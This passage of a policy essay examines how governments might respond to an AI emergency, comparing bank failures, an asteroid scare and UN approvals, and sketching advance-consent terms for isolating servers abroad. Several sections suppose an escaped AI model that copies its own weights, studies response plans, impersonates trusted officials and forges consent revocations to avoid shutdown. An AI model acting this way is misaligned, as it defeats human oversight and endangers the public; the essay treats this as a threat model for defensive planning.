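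The negotiators also had advantages that diplomats working on AI lack. They faced no emergency, and they were amending a treaty that had worked for almost three decades and already had a secretariat and regular meetings. An unsigned AI treaty would have no existing agreement to build on, and governments might have to adopt it in days.

### The plan that Switzerland left unused

After 2008, governments prepared for the next failure of a global bank. In 2011, the G20 group of large economies endorsed an international standard for resolution, which means winding up or restructuring a failing bank without causing a panic. The main tool is a bail-in, which wipes out the shareholders and turns the bank's bonds into new shares, so investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. Each global bank also has a crisis management group, in which regulators from its home country and the main foreign countries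 where it operates plan together.

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, was this system's first large test. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) is the fullest official account, published by the Financial Stability Board, which also wrote the standard. In October 2022, clients were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had already begun intensive meetings of the crisis management group that summer. Over the following months it valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order for a bail-in and gave foreign regulators English translations of the drafts. FINMA had expected to need seven to ten days to prepare a bail-in once a crisis began, but it cut this to five.

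A second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, a few days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Foreign regulators received near-final documents on Saturday morning and confirmed they were ready to support a bail-in. By Sunday, FINMA could have ordered one and reopened the bank on Monday with capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require.

The Swiss authorities chose instead to help a rival bank, UBS, buy Credit Suisse that day. They had not planned for a sale of the whole bank during resolution, because they thought the bank was too large and complex. To complete the deal outside resolution, the government issued an emergency decree that removed the need for a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. The Swiss National Bank offered two new lending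 facilities of up to 100 billion francs each.

The authorities feared that a bail-in, which would have converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares, would spread panic through already nervous markets. Customers might also have kept leaving a bank that had plenty of capital but no convincing business plan. Others doubt that the danger was so great. The FSB spoke to 13 large investors, who had generally expected a bail-in and saw the bank's troubles as specific to it. But staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, thought a bank would struggle to prepare the disclosures required for a bail-in in a single weekend. The authorities didn't try the bail-in, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

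The FSB concluded from the episode that its framework was sound, because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. The FSB was assessing its own rules, and its conclusion was generous, but the alternative was useful. FINMA would have used it if the merger talks had failed, so the government could negotiate without facing a disorderly collapse on Monday morning.

Much of the preparation also helped the deal that replaced the plan. Officials had spent months drafting a law that would let the state guarantee emergency loans to a failing bank, so the government could quickly issue its provisions as emergency legislation. Swissinfo reports that Swiss lawmakers later criticised the government for taking so long over the reform that this tool did not exist until the bank's final days. The crisis management group also helped. The SEC was invited to join in November 2022 but took some time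 to do so because its commissioners had to approve the terms, and their approval would have been hard to arrange during the final weekend.

The United States offers a rough comparison from that month. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators had done little planning specific to the bank, but they used existing legal powers to set up a temporary bank and protect deposits above the usual insurance limit. By 12 March the Federal Reserve had also created a new lending programme.

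These measures contained the immediate panic, although another large bank, First Republic, failed later that spring. The FSB found that missing information and immature systems made it harder to deal with the failed banks. Still, regulators with strong general powers acted over a weekend without a detailed plan. Months of preparation for one bank may therefore add less than the Credit Suisse case alone suggests.

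### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

The clearest test of an international trigger was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It later turned out to be about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city.

A United Nations committee had endorsed two groups for this purpose in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. The groups had agreed that IAWN would issue a warning when an asteroid more than 10 metres across had more than a 1% chance of impact. SMPAG would start planning possible missions at the same probability if the asteroid was larger than 50 metres and might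 hit within 50 years.

The dates below come mainly from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), in which Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, reconstructed the response to the asteroid from 900 emails and interviews with 36 specialists.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | The telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | Three independent centres agree that the chance of impact exceeds 1% |
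| 29 January | IAWN formally warns SMPAG and the UN's space office |
| 30 January | The UN office informs member states |
| 5–6 February | SMPAG meets and decides to keep monitoring the asteroid |
| 18 February | The estimated chance of impact peaks at 3.1% |
| 20 February | It falls well below 1% |
| 24 February | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The warning rule worked for asteroid 2024 YR4. It was the first asteroid to meet the criteria since the General Assembly acknowledged the two groups in 2015, as Kofler explains in *Near Earth Asteroids*. IAWN's notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3% chance of impact, the regions at risk and the date when the asteroid would fade from view. Governments received it three days after the centres had agreed on the figure. The final notice put the chance of impact at 0.004%.

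Borzych found that NASA sent every notice its rules required, despite two difficulties in January. Wildfires forced most of the analysts at its orbit centre in California to evacuate, and one of them, Davide Farnocchia, kept the centre's calculations going from Idaho. A new American administration took office on 20 January, and its staff did not know the notification procedure. Borzych was reviewing the response for the NASA office that coordinated it, so his praise deserves some caution, but the public notices confirm the main dates.

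Astronomers improvised where they had no rules. They set up a channel on Slack, a messaging service, because email was too slow for coordinating observations across countries. IAWN had a rule for when to send the first warning, but its steering committee had to decide when to send more. On 4 February, IAWN decided to send another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025).

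A different weakness was the lack of radar measurements just after the discovery, which might have prevented the scare. The operators of NASA's Goldstone radar were away for the holidays and did not know that the asteroid mattered, though nobody could yet be sure that it did. The more powerful Arecibo telescope would have had a better chance of ruling out an impact, but it had collapsed in 2020.

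SMPAG did not follow its own threshold so closely. The chance of impact had passed 1%, and the asteroid, estimated at 40 to 90 metres, was probably larger than 50 metres. Yet SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records its conclusion that it was too early for immediate action. The group treated its threshold as guidance and expected to lose little by waiting for observations up to April or May. The risk disappeared within three weeks, so the group was right to wait.

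Waiting might have done more harm if the risk had persisted. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025), the planetary scientist Patrick Michel said a successful mission to deflect or destroy the asteroid was "not infeasible" but would have no margin for error. A NASA team found that a reconnaissance mission could in theory have launched in December 2025, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said existing technology did not allow such a fast response.

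The plan also had a gap, because neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor threats to the Moon. By June 2025, the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and an impact could have endangered satellites. Observations ruled out an impact only in early 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

### What officials kept and what they set aside

Contacts were the most durable preparation. Swiss officials used the crisis management group to prepare a bail-in and then to tell foreign regulators about the possible merger. SMPAG had met weekly since August 2024 for an exercise about an imaginary asteroid, so its members were already working together when the real warning came. Contacts remain useful whatever officials decide, and people can build them without knowing what form the emergency will take.

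Data systems set up in advance worked nearly as well. FINMA could tell what Credit Suisse was worth because it had made the bank build tools to produce accounts within five days. The three orbit centres kept their own methods but checked one another's data, so governments did not have to rely on a single country's calculation. An international AI body would find this hard to copy because AI companies, unlike astronomers, who publish their observations, keep the most important evidence about their models to themselves.

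Drafts and legal powers helped even when officials used them for purposes nobody had planned. The Swiss draft law on emergency loans was meant for a bank in resolution, but the government used it to support a merger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators used general powers that did not require anyone to have foreseen the failure. These cases support the modular drafts that Chatham House recommends, and also broad powers for national authorities to isolate computers or stop a training run.

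Decisions made in advance held up less well. When the time came to follow their plans, both FINMA and SMPAG did something else. Neither choice looks foolish in hindsight. Officials in a crisis know things the planners did not, such as how nervous markets are that week or how soon better observations will arrive.

This flexibility can slow the response to a fast AI emergency. In the hypothetical case of the model that copied its own weights, the playbook cut approval from three days to two hours. If officials reopen the decision, they lose most of the time saved. They seem least likely to reopen it when the agreed step demands little. IAWN's warning took almost no effort to send and committed nobody to build a spacecraft, and the WHO's declaration in 2020 was similarly undemanding. A bail-in, by contrast, would have wiped out shareholders and imposed large losses on bondholders. Governments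 would therefore probably send an AI alert when they had promised to, and might isolate a few servers, but they would face much stronger pressure to reconsider an automatic halt to the whole industry.

Exercises can also teach the wrong lesson. Asteroid specialists had rehearsed starting work on missions at a lower level of risk than 2024 YR4 reached in January, but starting that early proved premature. Borzych recommends changing the exercises to match what people actually did. That makes sense for asteroids, because most turn out to be harmless after more observations. The same change would be riskier for AI, because the chance to contain a system may pass before the evidence improves.

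### Slower crises and simpler opponents

The emergencies differed greatly in speed, as these intervals show.

| Emergency | Interval | Length | Relevant preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Start of the attack to the end of its main spread | Less than a day | A software fix that many had not installed |
| 2024 YR4 | Agreement on a 1% chance of impact to notice for UN member states | 3 days | An agreed threshold and an international network |
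| Credit Suisse | Start of the second run to the merger agreement | 4 days | Months of planning for this bank |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Announcement of losses to the new lending programme | 4 days | General powers, but little planning for this bank |
| Financial crisis | Lehman's bankruptcy to the American rescue law | 18 days | Central banks and existing contacts |

Of these cases, only WannaCry moved as fast as the AI emergencies that worry planners most, and international arrangements played hardly any part in stopping it. With Credit Suisse, regulators had months to plan and several days to decide. The asteroid could not have hit for almost eight years, so a delay of a few weeks was tolerable. None of these cases shows how well a group of officials would perform with six hours to act.

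The sample is also small, and people chose these cases because they already knew how each had turned out. Crises that good preparation prevented are easy to miss, which may make planning look less useful than it is. But the bodies that made the plans also wrote much of the evidence in favour of those plans. Nobody can know whether Credit Suisse would have collapsed in March 2023 without the crisis management group. Silicon Valley Bank is only a loose comparison, since it was much smaller and simpler and operated under different laws.

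The largest difference between these earlier cases and an AI takeoff is that an AI system might work against the plan. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers publish. WannaCry had human authors, but the copies already spreading could not change their own code when a researcher found their weakness. Depositors and bondholders react to what they expect regulators to do, and may pull their money out sooner if they fear losses, but they aren't trying to defeat the regulators.

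A capable AI system trying to avoid shutdown could study a published plan and prepare for each step. It might act during a holiday or imitate a trusted colleague on an emergency channel. The informal contacts that served astronomers well would then be a weakness unless people could securely confirm whom they were talking to. Planners could keep some details secret and have a separate team, with its own AI systems, try to defeat the plan in exercises. They would have to repeat those exercises as AI systems improved.

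## Can international approval given in advance make fast national action legitimate?

A government that could act against an escaped AI system within hours may still not know how other governments would react. If American specialists broke into a foreign data centre to disable the system, the host state might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone had explained the purpose. States could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand that a certain kind of action would be justified, giving it ex ante legitimacy. In earlier crises, officials tended to keep their options open when a plan was demanding. Advance approval would let them do this, because it permits a government to act without obliging it to.

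### Accepted, legal and effective

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an action legitimate in the normative sense if it is morally justified, and in the sociological sense if people generally believe it is. Ex ante legitimacy is sociological, since it depends on what other governments accept. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane point out that states which reject an intervention can close their airspace to it and press their allies to stay out. They may also stop cooperating on unrelated matters such as trade.

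Legality is a separate question from legitimacy. In 1966, the International Court of Justice dismissed a case against South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. The political scientist Inis Claude predicted that many states would call South Africa's position possibly legal but certainly not legitimate. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo illegal but legitimate.

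Acceptance also does not make an action effective. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russian troops stayed. Coicaud's *The Law and Politics of International Legitimacy* describes the vote as a non-binding indication of international opinion. In an AI emergency, whether disconnecting a server worked would depend on choosing the right server, not on other governments' approval.

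### Computers at home and abroad

A state can switch off computers on its own soil without foreign permission, but it may want assurance that rivals will not exploit the pause. Suppose AI has made research ten times faster, and the United States halts that research for two weeks to search for hidden copies of a dangerous system. It would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks of progress at the old rate, and a rival could use the pause to catch up. Other states could promise in advance to pause their own largest projects for the same period, or at least not to steal model weights while American engineers are busy with the search.

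A domestic shutdown can also alarm foreigners. If the US government took control of every large American data centre overnight, the Chinese government might suspect a military project. Foreign hospitals and banks that rent those computers would lose service without knowing why. A form of notice agreed in advance, with an invitation to send observers, would make the true explanation easier to believe.

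Advance approval matters most when one state acts on computers in another. If the host state isolates the servers itself, a response playbook is enough. If it cannot or will not do so in time, another state might isolate them remotely or, at the extreme, bomb the building. Governments are far more likely to approve remote isolation in advance than bombing. Remote isolation is also a better test of advance approval, because it can be reversed if it was a mistake.

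### Why approval changes how states react

International bodies can influence states even without troops. Claude (1966), in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, described the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states do. Governments seek its approval because they compete for legitimacy as well as power.

Brewer (1972), in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations*, objected that Claude had not specified the grounds on which states give approval, and argued that those grounds must be moral. He also thought that a body confers more legitimacy if it has many members, because its decisions then seem to reflect a wide consensus, and less if one member dominates it. He thought the Organization of American States and the Warsaw Pact had little power to legitimise anything, because outsiders saw them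 as instruments of the United States and the Soviet Union. By this reasoning, a vote among America's allies would do little to reassure China about an American cyber operation.

Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), explains without appealing to moral conviction why the United States worked so hard for Security Council approval before driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, when it had the military strength to act without it. Foreign leaders could not tell whether the United States wanted only to free Kuwait or to dominate the region. Going through the Council slowed the United States down, limited its freedom of action, forced it to bargain, and exposed it to scrutiny afterwards. A state with larger ambitions would have been less willing to accept these burdens, so accepting them was evidence of limited aims.

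The same logic could apply to an AI emergency. To use invented numbers, suppose other states' acceptance is worth 3 to any government that wants to disable servers abroad, but they require it to admit observers and stop after three days. A government that only wants to contain an escaped system loses 1 under these conditions, so it accepts them. One that hopes to copy a rival's models under cover of the emergency loses 8, so it refuses. Strict conditions can therefore strengthen an honest government's position, because others can tell it apart from a dishonest one.

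Thompson also considers the foreign public, which knows little about the details and looks for a neutral guide. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over President Bush if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Approval from a coalition of like-minded states is a poor guide, because such states would probably have supported the action anyway. Security Council approval is more informative because the Council's members disagree about so much.

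The Gulf War fits this account well. The Council passed twelve resolutions before the fighting, almost forty countries contributed personnel, and senior American officials later said they had gone to the UN mainly for political reasons. Still, Iraq's invasion had alarmed most governments before the Council authorised anything, so nobody can say how much of the support came from the votes.

Advance approval would lose part of this effect. Accepting delay helps make the signal credible, and advance approval exists to avoid delay. An agreement signed three years earlier is also little evidence of what the current government wants. The limits on the action and the scrutiny it will receive have to provide the reassurance instead.

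A third account makes advance approval look more promising. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues that governments look to the Council mainly for reassurance about the consequences of using force, rather than for an independent ruling on law or morality. They treat its decisions as political agreements on the limits of acceptable action, which help states coordinate because each knows what the others are likely to tolerate or resist.

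States can agree on such a limit years before anyone tests it. If they had agreed that foreigners may disconnect a server in an emergency but may not copy its contents, a foreign ministry would know to protest the copying but not the emergency disconnection, and could expect other states to join the protest. Voeten's argument therefore supports writing down what states must not do as carefully as what they may do.

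### Holding both sides to account

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) sets out a scheme for the much graver decision of whether to use preventive force, meaning military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. They thought such force could be justified only under rules that protect weak countries from unjustified attack but still allow action against real dangers.

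Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force first signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body judge afterwards whether its claims were accurate and its use of force was proportionate. If the body finds against it, the state faces penalties such as paying compensation, and may lose much of its say over any territory it has occupied.

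States that opposed the action are accountable too. If the review finds that the danger was real and the intervention proportionate, they may have to help pay for reconstruction or peacekeeping. This gives them a reason to examine the evidence honestly. If the Council blocks the action, the state seeking to act can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold its own reviews before and after any action.

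A powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets with a third party beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement between the United States and Iran that ended the hostage crisis. The state might also use its veto to suppress an unfavourable review. To prevent this, the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which means they would need nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member could veto them.

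Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reviews criticisms of the scheme. Some critics fear that any general rule permitting preventive war would lead to too many wars. Others doubt that anyone could forecast distant threats well enough, or that the rules would bind powerful states without something close to a world government. Banta adds that the scheme neglects what happens after the fighting. He concludes that, had the 2003 Iraq war taken place under these rules, they would probably not have reduced the harm of the aftermath enough to make the war proportionate.

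Most of these criticisms are weaker when the action is to disconnect a few servers, because nobody has to topple a government or occupy a country. Forecasting is still a problem, because experts might agree that an AI system has escaped but disagree completely about what it will do next.

By their 2011 paper, Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of the coalition of democracies. China and Russia would probably see it as an alliance against them, and Chinese participants in discussions of a similar American proposal had vehemently rejected it. The same problem would arise with AI, where China's acceptance matters more than almost any other state's.

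They proposed relying on consent instead. A fragile democracy would sign a contract that lets chosen states intervene if violence overwhelms its government, for example in a military coup. The contract would state the conditions for intervention and how to decide which of the chosen states would act. The elected government could revoke it at will, but people who had seized power illegally could not. The Security Council could cancel the contract by a procedural vote.

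A state could consent in the same way to foreign action against an escaped AI system on its territory. It might do so because it lacks the expertise to respond itself, or because it expects foreigners to intervene anyway and wants to choose which ones. Revoking consent should require several weeks' notice and confirmation in person, because a revocation sent during an emergency could come from an AI system that has broken into the ministry's network. This requirement closely parallels Buchanan and Keohane's rule about coups.

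### Terms for an AI emergency

The table sketches what states might approve. The details are invented, but each term guards against a particular kind of abuse.

| Term | Example | Abuse it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | There is at least a one-in-three chance that servers in a member state hold a dangerous AI system that nobody controls, and the host has not isolated them within six hours of a warning | Bypassing a host that is willing to act |
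| Certification | Five of seven experts on standing duty must agree, and none may come from the host or the acting state | A state judging its own case |
| Permitted acts | Disconnect named servers, without copying, deleting or physically damaging anything | Spying and sabotage |
| Time limit | 12 hours, which the experts may extend to 72 hours in total | An emergency that never ends |
| Reporting | Tell the host before acting, and send all members a full record within a day | Secret operations |
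| Review | An independent commission reports within 60 days and can award compensation from a deposit | False or exaggerated evidence |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | A host that revokes its consent once it has something to hide |

Certification is the hardest of these to get right. *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"* (2011), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, asks who decides that the Security Council's failure to act is indefensible, since the Council may have good reasons not to intervene. Advance approval can narrow that question, because states would already have agreed that disconnecting servers is acceptable under the stated conditions. The experts would have to decide only whether the conditions hold. That is still difficult to judge, but it requires knowledge of computers more than of diplomacy.

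The ban on deletion protects the later review. If the action succeeds, the catastrophe does not happen, and the host can say it never would have happened. A preserved copy of the system would let the commission check that claim. Preserving a dangerous system is risky, so the copy would have to stay offline, guarded jointly by the host and the commission.

The commission should judge the decision by the evidence available at the time. If the experts certify cases that they give a 40% chance of being real escapes, and their estimates are accurate, six out of ten will be false alarms. A government that expected punishment for every false alarm would wait for certainty and often act too late. The deposit could compensate innocent customers after every mistake, with penalties reserved for governments that had lied or broken the terms. A host that had hidden evidence of a real escape would also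 face penalties, in line with Buchanan and Keohane's scheme.

### Forty-eight hours and a disputed log

Suppose an American AI company finds signs that one of its models has copied itself to a data centre in Brazil. An American cloud company runs the centre and can disconnect the servers remotely. Specialists expect that within 48 hours of the first sign, the model will have spread to machines nobody can list. Brazil has signed the advance approval, but its experts think the suspicious traffic is only a customer's backup.

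| Hours after the first sign | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The company finishes tracing the traffic |
| 11 | Washington warns Brazil and asks it to isolate the servers |
| 17 | Brazil declines, and the seven experts receive both sides' records |
| 23 | The experts put the chance of a real escape at 40% and certify the case |
| 24 | Washington tells Brazil that it is about to act |
| 30 | The cloud company's engineers finish disconnecting the servers |
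| 42 | The isolation ends unless the experts extend it |

The response finishes with 18 hours to spare. Without advance approval, Washington would have to choose at hour 17 between accepting Brazil's refusal and overriding a friendly government on its own authority. It could ask the Security Council to decide, but the Council would have only 31 hours to agree on evidence that the two countries' experts disagree about.

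As with a playbook's false alarms, officials should compare the harm a response prevents with the harm it causes, rather than apply a court's standard of proof, which might rule out acting on a 40% chance. Isolating some servers for half a day might cost customers $20 million, so at 40% odds it is justified if it would prevent more than $50 million of damage from a real escape (20 ÷ 0.4). Bombing the data centre could kill people and start a war, so it would need far stronger evidence. States should therefore set a separate standard of proof for each permitted act.

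The procedure would fail if the warning time were 24 hours, because the engineers would finish six hours late. States could save time by letting the experts start work alongside the host, at hour 11. If the experts took six hours and Washington needed another hour to notify Brazil, the engineers would finish at hour 24, just in time. The host would lose its chance to settle the matter privately, but it would still have six hours to act first.

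The experts might also refuse to certify a real emergency, for example because Washington could not reveal conclusive intelligence without exposing a spy. Washington would then be worse off than without the procedure, because acting alone would mean defying an official refusal. Allowing secret evidence would solve this problem, but the Iraq war showed that secret intelligence can be wrong.

### How states used earlier approvals

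African states gave unusually broad advance consent to intervention in 2000, when they adopted the African Union's founding act. Article 4(h) gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union's heads of state decide whether to intervene, and the government concerned does not have to consent again. The Ethics & International Affairs essay cites Article 4(h) to argue that advance consent is not new. It argues that states have seldom acted on such arrangements because they lacked political will, not because of legal obstacles.

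Events in Burundi a few years later support that view. In December 2015, as political violence grew, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. If Burundi refused, the council would recommend that the heads of state use Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and at the end of January 2016 the heads of state decided not to send the force without its consent.

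Many of those leaders may have feared setting a precedent that others could use against them. The article also left them the hardest decision, so the advance consent saved little time. An approval for AI emergencies would work faster if expert certification alone permitted action. States would probably accept this only for small steps like isolating servers, which demand much less of them than sending soldiers into a country whose government objects.

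Nobody used the African Union's approval, but a state can also stretch an approval far beyond what others thought they had agreed to, as the case of Iraq shows. In November 1990, the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. After the war, it made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's disarmament. In November 2002, it found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply.

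After failing to win support for another resolution, the United States and Britain argued in March 2003 that Iraq's breach had revived the authorisation of 1990. France, Russia and China had said when they voted for the 2002 resolution that it did not permit the automatic use of force. The American ambassador had told the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers". By the time of the invasion, the original authorisation was more than twelve years old. It had no expiry date, and the Council had not named anyone to decide whether a breach revived it.

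The dispute over Libya was about what the approval covered. On 17 March 2011, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour and five, including Russia and China, abstained. Air strikes began two days later, so the approval did allow fast action. But the campaign lasted seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. NATO governments argued that civilians would not be safe while his forces kept attacking them. Russia and China accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians as cover for regime change.

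These cases give good reason to fear that an approval will be treated as unlimited. An expiry date would have helped in both. Ending an open-ended authorisation takes a new Council resolution, which a permanent member can veto, whereas a member that wants to extend an expiring one needs the others' votes. A list of permitted acts would have helped too, because "all necessary measures" can cover almost anything.

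Diplomats often choose vague wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise, and military planners like the flexibility. A strict list of permitted actions for AI emergencies might omit the step needed to stop a system nobody had foreseen. That risk is probably worth taking, since states would be unlikely to sign a broader approval, and the experts could ask states to extend the list as more was learned.

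Strict terms still would not stop a powerful state that decided to ignore them, but they would make the violation easier to see, and abuse can make support harder to get later. After investigators failed to find the expected weapons in Iraq, The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that even an American consensus for another preventive war would be close to impossible. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's repression, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Russia had its own interests in Syria and might have vetoed the resolution anyway. Still, if one state misused an AI approval to spy, others would have good reason to revoke their consent before the next emergency.

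### Vetoes and governments that would act anyway

States can avoid a veto during the emergency by giving their approval through a treaty in which each consents to action on its own territory. The Security Council could keep the power to cancel the arrangement by a procedural vote, which is exempt from the veto, as Buchanan and Keohane propose. The permanent members would have to agree that this vote is procedural before they signed, because they can veto a decision to call a vote procedural. The United States objects to international authority over AI and might well refuse.

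There is also a case for keeping the veto. Claude likened it to an electrical fuse, which breaks the circuit before an overload starts a fire. He thought the Council should be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict, and this applies strongly to AI. Approval by a majority of states over Beijing's objection would not make China any less likely to treat an operation against its data centres as an attack. Advance approval could cover operations in China or the United States only if that country had itself consented, and even then the other would be wise to check that the consent still held. Advance approval would be more useful in the many other countries that host data centres.

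The most serious doubt about advance approval is that a government expecting a catastrophe might act whether or not it had approval, since governments would care least about permission in the emergencies that matter most. But the acting government would still need other people's help. Local engineers might have to disconnect cables, and telephone companies in several countries might have to block traffic. Chatham House finds that people can make crisis decisions quickly when others accept their authority, while responses fragment or stall when others contest it.

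Approval may also affect who pays. *The Preventive Use of Force* notes that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised. The United States was paying more than 80% in the early stages of the 2003 Iraq war, which the Council had not authorised. The comparison exaggerates the effect of approval, because Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had strong reasons of their own to pay in 1991. They provided about 60% of the foreign money that went to the United States, according to figures Thompson collected.

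If a government is determined to act, advance approval might matter most by changing what it does. Officials with a few hours and no agreed option may use whatever their armed forces have ready, which could be a missile strike. If they already have permission to disconnect the servers, and engineers who have practised doing it, they can try that first. The country hosting the servers would also know in advance what a permitted operation looks like, so it would have less reason to mistake one for the start of a war.

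## Will states agree to any of this before a crisis?

Training limits, response playbooks and advance approvals all require governments to give something up before an emergency has happened. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that they will almost never do so. His essay appears to date from early 2025, so the events of 2026 are a fair test of his argument.

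Leicht expects governments to sign AI agreements when their interests happen to line up, and he thinks better treaty design cannot make that happen sooner. He compares AI to the naval arms race after the First World War. The victors kept competing for four years, although the race was costly and the case for stopping was easy to make. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for a bigger fleet.

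### Why Leicht expects no early treaty

His argument has three premises. The first is that no leading state has a reason to seek an agreement the others could accept. An agreement without the United States would be close to worthless, because American companies build most of the leading models and the country controls much of the chip supply chain. But if Washington wanted AI companies to behave differently, it could regulate them at home. It has no standard that it wants others to copy, and what it wants from its allies is mostly unrelated to AI, such as bases and intelligence.

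Leicht thinks a Chinese proposal would fare no better, because any country that backed it would risk losing American chips and models. Each power has reason to resist verification, since it means showing outsiders something about models it regards as a strategic asset. He accepts that researchers have made verification more feasible, but doubts that either government would trust the result. Smaller countries know less about AI than the United States and China, and their attempts to restrain the two can look like attempts to catch up.

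Leicht's second premise is that governments disagree about how much AI matters, so they will not make the same sacrifices for it. His main evidence is how little bargaining he saw over a chip export rule from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unrestricted access. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht concluded from the lack of bargaining that most foreign ministries had barely noticed what was happening in AI. This evidence is thin, because governments may have lobbied in private or guessed that the next administration would drop the rule, as it did in May 2025.

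The third premise is that even if every government agreed today, some would change their minds during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act started as a technical law about product safety. When AI became famous halfway through the negotiations, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists and saw the law as economic policy. They reopened compromises they had played no part in making, and the act almost failed.

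Suppose, for illustration, that in any half-year there is a 30% chance that a major government changes its view enough to reopen the text. Talks lasting three years would then have a 12% chance of finishing undisturbed, while talks lasting six months would have a 70% chance. The possibility that governments will change their views is therefore at least as good a reason to hold short negotiations on narrow subjects as it is to wait. A change of view can also help, since a government that refuses to negotiate this year may be willing next year.

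Leicht concludes that international governance will come in reaction to events such as a cyberattack that threatens a state or the spread of a dangerous system to rogue groups. Heads of government would settle the terms at emergency summits, with hastily gathered advisers. This worries him, because the negotiators at Versailles in 1919 also worked under political pressure and sidelined their experts, with disastrous results. A better model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, although the United States left it three years later.

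He recommends two kinds of preparation. The first is to raise awareness of AI among governments that might mediate or provide a neutral venue, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, so that they already know the basics when a crisis begins. The second is to draft proposals in advance and keep them ready. They should be narrow, written in the vocabulary of the ministry that would use them, and easy to split up, so that leaders in a late-night crisis meeting can adopt one clause without the rest.

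### The deadlock thesis

Wilkinson and colleagues, whose unsigned treaties are a more elaborate version of Leicht's drawer, describe the same situation as a deadlock. They list three barriers besides the reluctance of Washington and Beijing. First, international institutions are weak, partly because the United States has been leaving them, and bodies that work by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. Second, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while a December 2025 forecast put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion. This comparison overstates the problem, because regulators do not need to match what companies spend on buildings and chips. Third, governments and citizens increasingly disagree about which evidence to believe.

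Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to weaken some of the obstacles to agreement, because leaders under pressure decide faster and find it harder to defend a veto. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, states adopted binding conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The Cold War had previously blocked such rules. The drafters could also work from voluntary guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published.

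The Chatham House paper gives much the same account of American and Chinese interests as Leicht, whom it cites on another subject. The two are better treated as one argument than as two independent findings.

### The case for building first

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, reject the idea that serious institutions have to wait for a disaster. Simon Chesterman is a law professor in Singapore and Wendy Hall a computer scientist in Southampton, and both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They give four reasons for acting now:

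- AI advances faster than governments can write laws or hire regulators.
- National rules are diverging although the companies and the harms cross borders, and most countries will end up importing rules they had no part in writing.
- Companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability.
- Without deliberate effort, a few countries will get most of the benefits and the rest will share the risks.

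One proposal is for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a common body of evidence, support shared standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments train regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. The agency could build on a network of national AI institutes that already work together on how to measure and evaluate models.

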